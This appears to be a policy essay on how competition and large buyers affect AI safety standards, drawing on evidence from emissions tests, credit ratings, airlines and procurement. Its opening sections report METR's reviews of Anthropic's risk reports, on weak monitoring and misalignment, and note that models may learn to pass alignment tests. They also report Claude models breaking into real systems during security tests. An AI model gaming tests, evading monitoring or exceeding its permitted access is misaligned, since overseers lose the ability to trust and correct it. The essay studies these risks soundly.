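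The Index is a fairly weak guide to safety. Only ten of its 100 points come under its headings for risks and for measures against them, so a company can score well by describing its data and electricity use. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so customers can't tell whether a model passed a test only because the answers were in its training data. The scores also go out of date quickly. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, the 2025 edition covers Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3. A customer choosing a model a year later will be choosing among their successors.

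### What could an outside reviewer confirm?

An independent reviewer could in principle make a developer's disclosures credible without the developer publishing everything. Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of this, because the company has let METR see material that customers can't.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. The argument in its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped Anthropic's notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the misalignment Anthropic does know about. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. It had rated that risk "very low" in its previous report, according to the commentary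 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, examined this argument in October in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which will stop being true as models improve, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader who suspected that the omissions were unfavourable to Anthropic would have been right.

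The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't check its facts against the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

An earlier review ended similarly. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

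Giving a reviewer more access helps the reviewer more than it helps the customer. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. The next month, METR published two reports based on extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

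On that explanation, competition itself discourages developers from proving that their systems are safe, because disclosure also helps their rivals. The closer the race, the more this help harms the developer that discloses. Customers then have to trust the reviewer's judgement instead of the developer's.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, also doubts that there is much to verify yet. Companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and a model that does well on an alignment test may have learned in training how to pass it. Developers have also sometimes changed their safety frameworks without announcing it, so even a customer who read one before signing may be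 relying on an old version.

Developers don't fully know how safe their own products are, either. The August commentary reports that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier (an automated filter) related to chemical and biological weapons. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how it found a fourth only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Even answering honestly, the company could not have given a customer the correct count in July.

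Anthropic did at least publish these findings. The August report also disclosed that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had not monitored some agents that had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz picks out both, among other items, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If customers don't penalise other developers for staying silent, admissions like these can make the developer that looks hardest for problems seem the most dangerous.

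### Why would a fully informed customer still pay too little?

Better information would help customers reward the safety that they experience themselves. A hospital wants a model that gives reliable answers, keeps patient data private and can't be hijacked by a malicious email. If it could compare products on these points, it would pay more for the better one, because a failure would harm the hospital itself.

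Other kinds of safety mostly benefit people who aren't customers. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, for example, harmed outside organisations. A filter that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon protects everyone, but customers mainly notice it when it blocks a legitimate question. "Resistance to misuse" covers both kinds of safety, since it can mean protecting customers from attackers or preventing customers from using the model to harm others.

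A safeguard can be worth far more to the world than to the developer's customers. As a made-up example, suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion, and a $20 million safeguard reduces its probability by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard is worth $100 million to the world, five times its cost. Suppose also that the developer has 10,000 business customers, each of which would bear a millionth of the loss. The safeguard is worth $100 to each customer, or $1 million in total, which is a twentieth of its cost.

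In practice they would pay even less. Each customer gets the protection whether it buys from this developer or from a less careful rival, as long as enough others keep paying for the safeguard. If one customer's choice changes the safeguard's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000, choosing the careful developer is worth one cent to that customer. This is true even though the customer in the example knows every number exactly.

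Customers may pay for some public safety without meaning to, when a measure that protects them also protects others. Good security around a developer's computers, for example, can protect customers' data as well as the model's weights. Some customers will also pay for public safety out of conscience, or because they fear that a disaster would shut down a supplier they depend on. Liability would add a financial reason to invest in safety if courts made a developer or its customers pay for harm to others.

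Amodei's own account fits the example. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei named very strong biological safeguards among the steps that had been "very costly to us commercially while having strong safety benefits". He was answering a critic, so he had an obvious interest in saying so. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

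A large government differs from other customers because much of the harm would fall on its own population. If its citizens would bear a quarter of the loss in the example, the safeguard is worth $25 million to them, which is more than it costs. The government could therefore have reason to pay for the whole safeguard itself, provided that the agency signing the contract treats the public's losses as its own.

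## Where has competition lowered standards in other industries, and where has it not?

Buyers who can't tell how safe a product is give its maker little reason to make it safer. In some markets, buyers can tell and want a lower standard.

### When the customer wants a lenient result

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicles for excess pollution, and fixes the price of a test. Between 2007 and 2010 the price was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. These businesses therefore couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but they could by passing cars that should fail. Most also do repairs, so losing a customer would cost them much more than a test fee. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, came to over $2,200 a year, and the gross margin on such work was typically 50%.

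Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations and counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. After adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, they found that each extra rival raised a station's pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that for each extra rival, a station passed roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a station had about six rivals.

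The researchers inferred cheating from pass rates and never observed it directly. Stations don't choose their locations at random, so cars in areas with many stations might have been cleaner. Several comparisons make this unlikely. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. The pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations, did not rise either.

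Competition raised the pass rates of cars from 2000 or earlier by about 0.25 points per rival station, but had almost no effect on newer cars. The stations, their rivals and the drivers' wishes were much the same for both groups, but the test left more room for cheating on the older cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the memory of the car's computer, which then needs some driving time to recheck the car's systems. The rules let older cars take the test with two of these checks unfinished but newer cars with only one, which makes the trick harder to use on newer cars.

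Each extra rival raised new stations' pass rates about four times as much as established stations'. But with no rival nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost a full point lower than an established one's, and it caught up only when the new station had more than four rivals within 0.2 miles, which few stations did. These figures are less dramatic than Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that newcomers lead the race to the bottom.

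Credit rating agencies face a similar temptation, because the company that issues a bond pays for the rating while investors read it for free. The agencies used to charge investors, but that depended on stopping customers from sharing the ratings, and the practice faded in the early 1970s as photocopying became cheap. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others to study how the two older agencies reacted.

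Where Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one in five firms had a Standard & Poor's rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, the figure fell to about one in nine. Ratings also became less informative. In one of the paper's estimates, where Fitch's share was low, firms with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an "investment grade" rating, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

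Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. An agency that inflates a rating pleases a client now but risks its reputation, which is worth protecting only for the future profits it brings. Competition reduces those profits, so agencies have less reason to protect their reputations. If this is right, brand names, which Akerlof saw as a remedy when buyers can't judge quality, may protect customers less as competition grows.

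The main weakness of this evidence is that Fitch chose where to expand. Becker and Milbourn ruled out several alternative explanations, including that Fitch simply grew in booming industries. But when Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. For ratings of governments, the effect seems to depend on the rival. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore much weaker than the evidence on emissions tests.

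Becker and Milbourn also point to stock analysis, a related business in which competition seems to have helped. Analysts' forecasts prove right or wrong within months, and the investors who use them pay for them indirectly. A bond's first rating, by contrast, may come 10 or 20 years before the bond matures, and the company being rated pays for it.

### When being first brings the credit

In structural biology, nobody pays for a lower standard. Scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, where anyone can look up an objective measure of quality: how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data. The field is unusually good for studying haste because it has this measure and because two teams often work on the same protein without knowing how far the other has got, with most of the attention going to the first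 to publish.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, predicted how often other researchers would cite each protein structure, using facts that scientists would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Promising structures (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than unpromising ones (the 10th percentile). Scientists finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

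Adjusting for the size and complexity of the structures reduced the gap in quality by only 10%, which suggests that the gap does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work out. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less to gain from coming first. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, but they also tend to work on simpler structures, which may explain part of the difference. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who read that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

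Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but this cost more than it would have for the first team to slow down. Solving a protein again usually takes a whole new experiment, which typically costs $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

The biologists rushed for a much smaller reward than in the experimental race of Fernández Domingos and Han, where the winner took the whole prize. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the biologists' races are not winner-take-all, and that teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

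### Is it the rivals or the lack of money?

Competition can also lower standards indirectly, by reducing profits until a firm can't afford its usual precautions. This calls for a different remedy, because the number of rivals a firm has doesn't by itself determine how much money it has.

Airlines offer the longest record on profit and safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that an increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating profit margin (one standard deviation) was followed by a 7.4% lower accident rate the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it exists not only because some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety.

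The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, with no clear link among the largest. Rose suggests that regulators may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines may find it easier to raise money. But accidents are so rare that the main estimate is imprecise (a coefficient of −0.97 with a standard error of 0.54), and the accident data alone can't establish that small and large airlines differ. Reports of near misses and other incidents provide clearer evidence of a difference, but airlines may not file them consistently.

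The United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, which greatly increased competition. Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and federal safety rules stayed in force, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition by itself makes firms dangerous.

Later research also complicates the link between profit and safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, and accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target. Madsen, who conducted the study, doubts that managers consciously trade safety for a financial goal. If this pattern is right, a firm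 that can just reach its target by trimming costs may be a greater concern than one that is clearly failing.

Two studies of American supermarkets more directly separate the effect of competition from that of weak finances. Both use records behind the US Consumer Price Index to measure quality by how often products a shop normally sells are out of stock. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, found that shops facing more competition ran out of products less often. Competition from Walmart reduced how often large chains ran out by about a third. But Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, found that supermarkets that took on heavy debt ran out more often, apparently because they were saving cash to pay lenders at the risk of losing customers.

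Competition therefore raised quality in this industry, while debt lowered it. Walmart does not choose its locations at random, and shops that borrow heavily may differ from others in other ways, so neither result is as strong as one from an experiment. An empty shelf is also about the most visible fault a shop can have. A customer who can't find milk notices at once and can go to another shop. The studies don't show whether the same shops cut back on something less visible, such as cleaning the storeroom.

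### Do governments follow one another down?

Carruthers and Lamoreaux concluded that true regulatory races among governments are rare. American environmental enforcement is a good test because the federal government sets many of the rules but leaves much of the inspecting and fining to the states. A state that wants to attract a factory can therefore inspect and fine polluters less without changing any law.

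In a race to the bottom, a state should relax its enforcement of environmental rules when its rivals enforce them less strictly than it does. When its rivals are stricter, it should leave its enforcement unchanged, because it already has the advantage. If states follow their rivals in both directions, the cause is something other than a race to the bottom, such as imitation or competition for residents who want clean air.

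Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for a race to the bottom in state enforcement of federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to enforcement in the states with which they competed for investment, but they did not show the lopsided pattern of loosening enforcement to match laxer rivals without tightening it to match stricter ones. For a 2007 thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, Konisky also surveyed state regulators and found that competition led some states to weaken their efforts and others to strengthen them.

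For some time this was among the better evidence against a race to the bottom, but it has not held up entirely. A year earlier, Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, had found the lopsided pattern in enforcement of surface mining rules, where states responded to their rivals when their own enforcement was stricter. Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of data on surface mining and air pollution in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, and found robust evidence of the lopsided pattern in both. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents, which suggests that states are freer to undercut one another when they expect less federal supervision.

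The newer study covers more than twice as many years, so it deserves more weight on air pollution. It does not cover water or hazardous waste, so the earlier result still stands for those. Neither study shows how far standards fell overall. States can lower their standards slightly in response to one another for decades and still be much stricter than they were before the federal rules existed.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, compared 135 countries over 17 years and found that when other countries cut their labour standards, a country tended to cut its own. The link was stronger for labour practices (what governments enforce) than for labour laws. A government that wants to attract investors without provoking its voters has a reason to leave the law alone and send fewer inspectors.

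Their statistics do not distinguish a race to the bottom from a race to the top as sharply as the title suggests, because a positive link between countries' standards would spread improvements as well as declines. Their measure of standards is also narrow, covering only collective rights, such as the right to form a union and bargain. Janz and Messerschmidt cite research warning that these rights are a poor proxy for working conditions. Im and McLaren (2021) show that even in a model where stronger labour rights can only deter investors, theory doesn't predict whether globalisation will lower or raise standards, and their preliminary data show no strong effect either way.

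The difference between law and practice matters for AI because published safety frameworks are the easiest part of a developer's standards to track. If developers behave like these governments, their practice will weaken before their frameworks do. But a framework is easier to rewrite than a labour law, so the gap between framework and practice may be smaller.

### Which features went with decline, and does AI development share them?

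The table compares the four cases in which researchers measured the effect of competition among firms or scientists.

| Case | Does the payer want leniency? | Does the harm fall mainly on others? | Is poor quality hard to see? | Does being first bring most of the credit? | What did competition do to quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Yes | Yes, on people who breathe the air | Yes | No | Lowered it |
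| Credit ratings | Yes | Yes, on investors | Yes, for years | No | Lowered it, though this is disputed |
| Protein structures | No | Yes, on later researchers | No, the scores are public | Yes | Lowered it |
| Supermarket stock | No | No, on the customer | No | No | Raised it |

Four cases can't prove a rule, and researchers tend to study markets where they already suspect something is wrong. But standards in the table seem to decline for more than one reason. They can fall without a race to be first if the payer wants leniency, and a race can lower them even when nobody wants leniency. The only feature all three declines share is that somebody outside the deal bears much of the harm.

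AI development has this feature, since a customer suffers only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe. But a catastrophe could also ruin the developer, and in the models of racing, this risk can restrain a selfish firm. A garage that passes a dirty car in an emissions test loses almost nothing when the air gets worse. In this respect an AI developer is more like an airline, which loses aircraft and passengers when it cuts safety too far. However, airlines have had enough accidents for insurers and regulators to learn what causes them, and they operate under detailed federal safety rules. AI developers have no comparable record of accidents to learn from and mostly operate without such supervision.

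Every driver with a faulty car wants a lenient test, and because the state fixes the price, leniency is the main thing a testing station can offer. Some AI customers want leniency too, but most benefit from a reliable and secure model, and developers can also compete on price and capability. Pressure for leniency should therefore concentrate on the safeguards that get in customers' way, such as misuse filters and usage restrictions.

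AI audits could become much more like emissions tests and credit ratings. The White House commitment of September 2026 includes independent audits. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, and auditors compete for the work, an auditor that gives a bad report risks losing its client, just as a garage that applies emissions tests strictly risks losing customers. The comparison with stock analysts suggests that it would help if someone who relies on the audit paid for it.

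Competition may well improve the reliability of AI models, because customers notice an unreliable model quickly, as they notice an empty store shelf. It may not improve resistance to catastrophic misuse, which, like the soundness of a 20-year bond, is hard for buyers to judge at the time of purchase. Disclosure alone may not solve this problem. Protein structures had objective, public quality scores, and scientists still rushed the most important work. Published safety scores will do little if customers and investors reward whoever releases first.

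The results for older cars in New York suggest that how much leeway a standard leaves matters more. Competition raised pass rates where the rules were loose but barely raised them where the rules were tighter. Many safety frameworks are similarly loose, so replacing their vague phrases with definite thresholds should make them harder to erode. But a garage can't rewrite the state's test, while a developer can remove its own thresholds, as xAI did. Precise wording therefore probably protects a standard only if the developer can't easily change it.

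The reward for being first is the hardest feature to compare. A team that loses the race for a protein can never be first to solve it, whereas an AI developer that releases second can be first with its next model a few months later. AI developers should therefore be less tempted to rush any single release, unless an early lead lasts, for instance because the leader can use its own models to speed up its research. The biologists' haste wasted money and time, but another laboratory can redo a careless protein structure for $120,000, whereas a more careful rival could not undo a catastrophe caused by an AI developer's haste.

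## When does a large buyer raise standards for a whole market?

A government or a large company can account for a tenth or more of a supplier's sales, and it may want a stricter product. If the supplier changes its product to keep that buyer, other customers may get the better version too. By contrast, a driver who wants a dirty car to pass its emissions test is asking for leniency, and brings the garage only one fee and perhaps some repair work.

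A large buyer raises standards for a whole market in three steps. First, it makes a requirement a condition of the sale. The supplier then pays a fixed cost to meet it, for instance by redesigning a product or training staff, and this cost is the same however many units it sells. The third step, the spillover, is the most likely to fail. In this step, the improved product or skill reaches customers who never asked for it, because supplying it to them costs little.

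### One supplier and one large buyer

Suppose a supplier expects to sell 100 units of a product at a profit of 10 each, or 1,000 in all. A large buyer says it will buy only if the product has a new safeguard. Adding the safeguard costs 150 for design and testing, plus 1 for each unit, and no other customer will pay extra for it. The supplier may be able to make a separate version for the large buyer, which costs a further 20.

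| What the supplier does | Profit if the buyer is 10% of sales | Profit if the buyer is 40% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and loses the buyer | 900 | 600 |
| Puts the safeguard in every unit | 750 | 750 |
| Makes a separate version for the buyer | 820 | 790 |

If the supplier can make only one version, the buyer with 10% of sales doesn't get its safeguard, because the supplier earns 900 by refusing and only 750 by complying. The supplier complies once the buyer's share passes 25%, so the buyer with 40% gets its safeguard, and every other buyer gets it too at no extra charge. Four buyers with 10% each would therefore succeed if they acted together and asked for the same safeguard.

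The separate version removes the spillover. The supplier now earns 790 by giving the safeguard to the 40% buyer alone, compared with 750 by putting it in every unit. The large buyer is no worse off, but the other customers again go without the safeguard. They would get it only if keeping two versions cost the supplier more than the 60 it saves by leaving the safeguard out of their units.

Divisibility therefore depends on how much a second version would cost to run and how much the developer would lose by giving the safeguard to customers who didn't ask for it. A safeguard that other customers never notice may spread to them even if a second version would be fairly cheap. But if a safeguard keeps blocking their legitimate questions, the developer has a reason to build a second version without it.

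Separate versions make it easier for a buyer to get what it wants for itself. In the example, the share it needs falls from 25% to about 19%. The buyer with 10% still falls short, but could make up the difference by paying 8 more per unit.

Now suppose the supplier has put the safeguard in every unit, and the large buyer later drops its requirement but keeps buying. The supplier can't recover the 150 it spent, but it can save 1 per unit by removing the safeguard, or 100 over the next 100 units. It will do so unless switching back costs more than that or customers have come to value the safeguard. Even after a large investment, then, a higher standard lasts only if dropping it would cost the supplier more than it saves.

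The same arithmetic applies when the large buyer wants a less safe product. Suppose the product already has a safeguard and the 40% buyer wants it removed. If removal costs 150 and each unit without the safeguard earns 1 less, perhaps because of complaints and legal claims, the table stays the same. If the seller makes only one version, every customer loses the safeguard. A cheap separate version limits that loss to the large buyer, just as it would keep other customers from benefiting from a good requirement.

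A buyer that wants weaker safeguards may even need a smaller share of sales than one that wants stronger safeguards. Removing a safeguard is often cheaper than developing one, and customers may not notice that it has gone. If removal costs 20 and doesn't affect the profit per unit, a buyer with just over 2% of sales can get the safeguard removed for everyone. The US military made this kind of demand in 2026 when it sought fewer limits on AI models, though a developer can easily change the limits in one buyer's contract without changing them for others.

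### When cities built green, did private developers follow?

In the early 2000s, dozens of Californian cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. Most chose LEED, a certification from the non-profit US Green Building Council based on points for features such as water efficiency. Many of these rules didn't apply to private developers, so a rise in private certification would suggest that their effects had spread beyond the cities' own buildings.

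In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) compared 26 cities that had a green procurement rule with 180 that had none, from 2001 to 2008. They matched the cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how environmentally minded residents were. Each additional year a rule was in force was associated with 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, an increase of about 30% over the average of 7.4 registrations per city in the comparison for the whole period.

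Cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one also had about 12% more private registrations than similar cities elsewhere. This is useful evidence because cities with a rule might also have quietly favoured green projects when they issued building permits, but that can't explain the higher number in neighbouring cities.

The spillover seems to have come through trained professionals. Architects, engineers and contractors can take an exam to become LEED professionals, and their number rose about 22% faster in the cities with a rule, though this estimate is less certain. Simcoe and Toffel argue that developers had been waiting for trained architects, while architects had been waiting for developers who wanted LEED buildings. A city that promised to build several gave the architects a reason to train. Someone who has learned to design a green library can use the same knowledge on a private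 office block, so the training was hard to reserve for one customer.

Two other explanations fit the evidence poorly. The rules had no more effect in greener cities, where more people would have wanted LEED buildings, which counts against the idea that they worked by making people aware of LEED. The effect was also no larger in small cities, though it should have been if the rules had worked by making suppliers compete and cut prices, because small cities had less competition to begin with.

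The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When the researchers compared each city with itself before and after the rules began, the increase in private registrations was no longer statistically significant in the cities with rules, although it was in the larger group of neighbouring cities. More professionals in those neighbours had been qualifying even before then, perhaps because people expected the rules.

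Conditions were also unusually favorable. Governments account for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair. LEED was new, so government purchasing could break a deadlock over adopting it. Developers also had a financial reason to follow, because certified buildings earned 3 to 5% higher rents, according to other studies. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same result where governments buy little and the private benefits are small. That caution applies to AI safeguards that mainly protect third parties.

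### What remained when the contracts ended?

The Californian cities kept their rules throughout the period studied, so the study can't show whether the higher standard would have lasted without them. Testing that requires cases in which a buyer stops buying. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller 2017) examines thousands of such cases.

From 1965 until January 2025, when the government revoked the rule, companies that sold to the US federal government had to take active steps against discrimination in hiring. During the years Miller studied, a company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to check whether each of its workplaces employed fewer minority workers than expected given the local labour market. If so, it had to set goals and make a "good faith" effort to reach them. These duties ended when the company stopped being a contractor.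 Because companies often win and lose contracts, Miller could follow the same workplaces before, during and after a contract.

The main sample covered 36,030 workplaces that became subject to the rule at some point between 1978 and 2004 and were later free of it for the rest of that period. Miller compared them with workplaces that had never been subject to it. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees moved in parallel in the two groups. Five years after the first contract, the share had risen by about 0.8 percentage points more in the contractors' workplaces, from an average of roughly 14%.

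It kept rising after the contracts ended, though more slowly than just before, and gained another 0.8 points in five years. The difference was still visible more than a decade later.

Companies that won another contract kept up their efforts no more than those that didn't, which suggests that the hope of another contract wasn't the reason they persisted. Miller suggests that the rule instead led companies to invest in "screening capital", meaning better ways of judging applicants, such as trained recruiters, job tests and links with schools. A company that has paid for these has little reason to drop them, and they help it find good workers it used to overlook. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a change lasts if it is cheap to keep. The evidence is only suggestive, though. Miller couldn't rule out that employers had simply learned that their beliefs about Black workers were wrong,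 or that Black applicants preferred workplaces that already employed other Black people.

The government achieved this with very little enforcement. In 2004 it reviewed about 1% of the workplaces covered, and by 2001 it had barred only 43 companies from federal contracts. Enforcement may still have mattered, because the gains were larger in companies with several workplaces, which were historically more likely to be audited.

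This is the clearest evidence that the effects of a buyer's requirement can last after the buyer is gone, but Miller shows only that the change lasted at the companies that made it. An upward ratchet would also require their rivals to copy it. The rule also may not have worked in every period. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a Census Bureau working paper, applied an approach based on Miller's to the years 2000 to 2014 and found that the rule had no effect on hiring or on any minority group's share of employees.

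### How much did a government order do for airbags?

In October 1981 the US road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. Raymond Peck, the head of the agency, had made the decision, but he still wanted airbags on the road and asked the carmakers to offer them voluntarily. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), General Motors and Chrysler weren't keen, but Ford was still paying for a disused pilot plant. Peck and Ford worked out a plan for the government to order 5,000 compact cars with an airbag for the driver.

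The order was tiny for an industry that sold millions of cars a year, and by the arithmetic above it should have achieved nothing. It worked because Ford had already paid for the plant and the government covered the extra cost, which GAO, Congress's auditor, put at about $1,050 a car in *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). But Ford could leave airbags out of its other cars, so the order alone did little for other drivers. Ford hoped private fleets would raise the total to 35,000.

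The order could pass on experience with airbags. The government later bought another 1,500 of these cars, and the safety agency also had airbags fitted to 539 police cars. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) reported that airbags had inflated in 167 crashes and that none of the drivers had suffered a severe injury. These numbers were reassuring, though GAO had warned from the start that the fleets were too small to show how much airbags reduce injuries and deaths.

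By then the government had brought back a requirement for automatic protection. The 1984 rule covered 10% of each carmaker's cars in the 1987 model year, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and 100% in 1990. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) found that the three big Detroit carmakers sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. In 1991 Congress went further and required airbags in practically all new cars from the 1997 model year.

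The law explains the timing of this jump much better than an order for 5,000 cars five years earlier. But it doesn't explain why carmakers chose airbags over automatic belts, which were cheaper and also met the rule until Congress acted. Japanese companies mostly used the belts at first. Only 6% of their 1990 models sold in America had airbags, compared with a third of American companies' cars. Two years later the Japanese share was 54%, slightly higher than the American one, although the airbag requirement was still years from taking effect.

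Airbags seem to have spread mainly because customers wanted them. Mannering and Winston (1995) conclude in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers would pay more as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. Abeles gives more weight to the law, writing that regulation "to a great extent forced" the race to install airbags, but agrees that buyers had come to care more about safety. Albaum, a former officer of an insurer that had campaigned for airbags, notes that they also spread quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe because customers there wanted them.

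These accounts are compatible, since the law forced carmakers to install some kind of automatic protection and customers preferred the airbag to the belt. Nobody has worked out how much of the airbag's spread was due to each, or to the government's order. The order probably helped keep the technology alive in the years without a rule, and the technology's good record may have made airbags easier to sell. But most of the spread came from the legal requirement and from customers who wanted to protect themselves.

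### Do private buyers need to threaten their suppliers?

Companies also impose standards on their suppliers. Clothing brands, for instance, had codes of conduct for their suppliers' factories long before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than a thousand people. After the collapse, 29 companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target, formed an alliance to improve safety in the factories that supplied them. One of its programmes enforced a new Bangladeshi law that required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers.

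*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) tested this programme in a randomised experiment run with the alliance, which provides stronger evidence than any of the comparisons above. Of 84 factories, 41 were chosen at random to go through six months of enforcement. They complied with the law significantly better than the others, with no significant loss of efficiency. Measures of actual safety also improved, but only slightly, according to VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*.

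Boudreau reported in an earlier version of the paper that well-managed factories accounted for the average improvement. Badly managed ones became neither safer nor more compliant, and their workers grew less satisfied with their jobs. A buyer's demands alone apparently raise standards only at suppliers with the management to meet them.

The alliance also had two advantages over a single brand. Its 29 members made the same demand at once, so a factory couldn't easily escape it by favouring one brand over another. And because a safety committee serves the whole factory, workers who sew for brands outside the alliance also benefit. A factory can hardly make its stairways safe only for the workers on one customer's orders.

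The experiment compared enforcement with no enforcement, so it can't show whether the threat of lost orders was essential. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) comes closer, using audits of 1,366 of Gap's supplier factories in 33 countries between 2010 and 2019. Auditors visited each factory about once a year and checked for more than 700 kinds of violation, from blocked fire exits to unpaid overtime. A formula turned the results into a score, and a factory below a fixed mark failed.

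A factory that just fails is very similar to one that just passes, because neither can control its score exactly. Even the auditors didn't know the score until they were back at the office. If the factories that just failed do better at the next audit than those that just passed, the failing grade probably caused the difference.

Until 2016, Gap gave factories with failing grades advice and closer attention but almost never stopped buying from them. A failing grade had no measurable effect on the next audit. From mid-2016, Gap also warned these factories that they could lose its orders if they didn't improve. The managers who placed the orders began to attend the meetings, and Gap dropped far more of the factories that kept failing. Under this system, a failing grade raised a factory's next score by 0.8 standard deviations and made it 22 percentage points more likely to pass.

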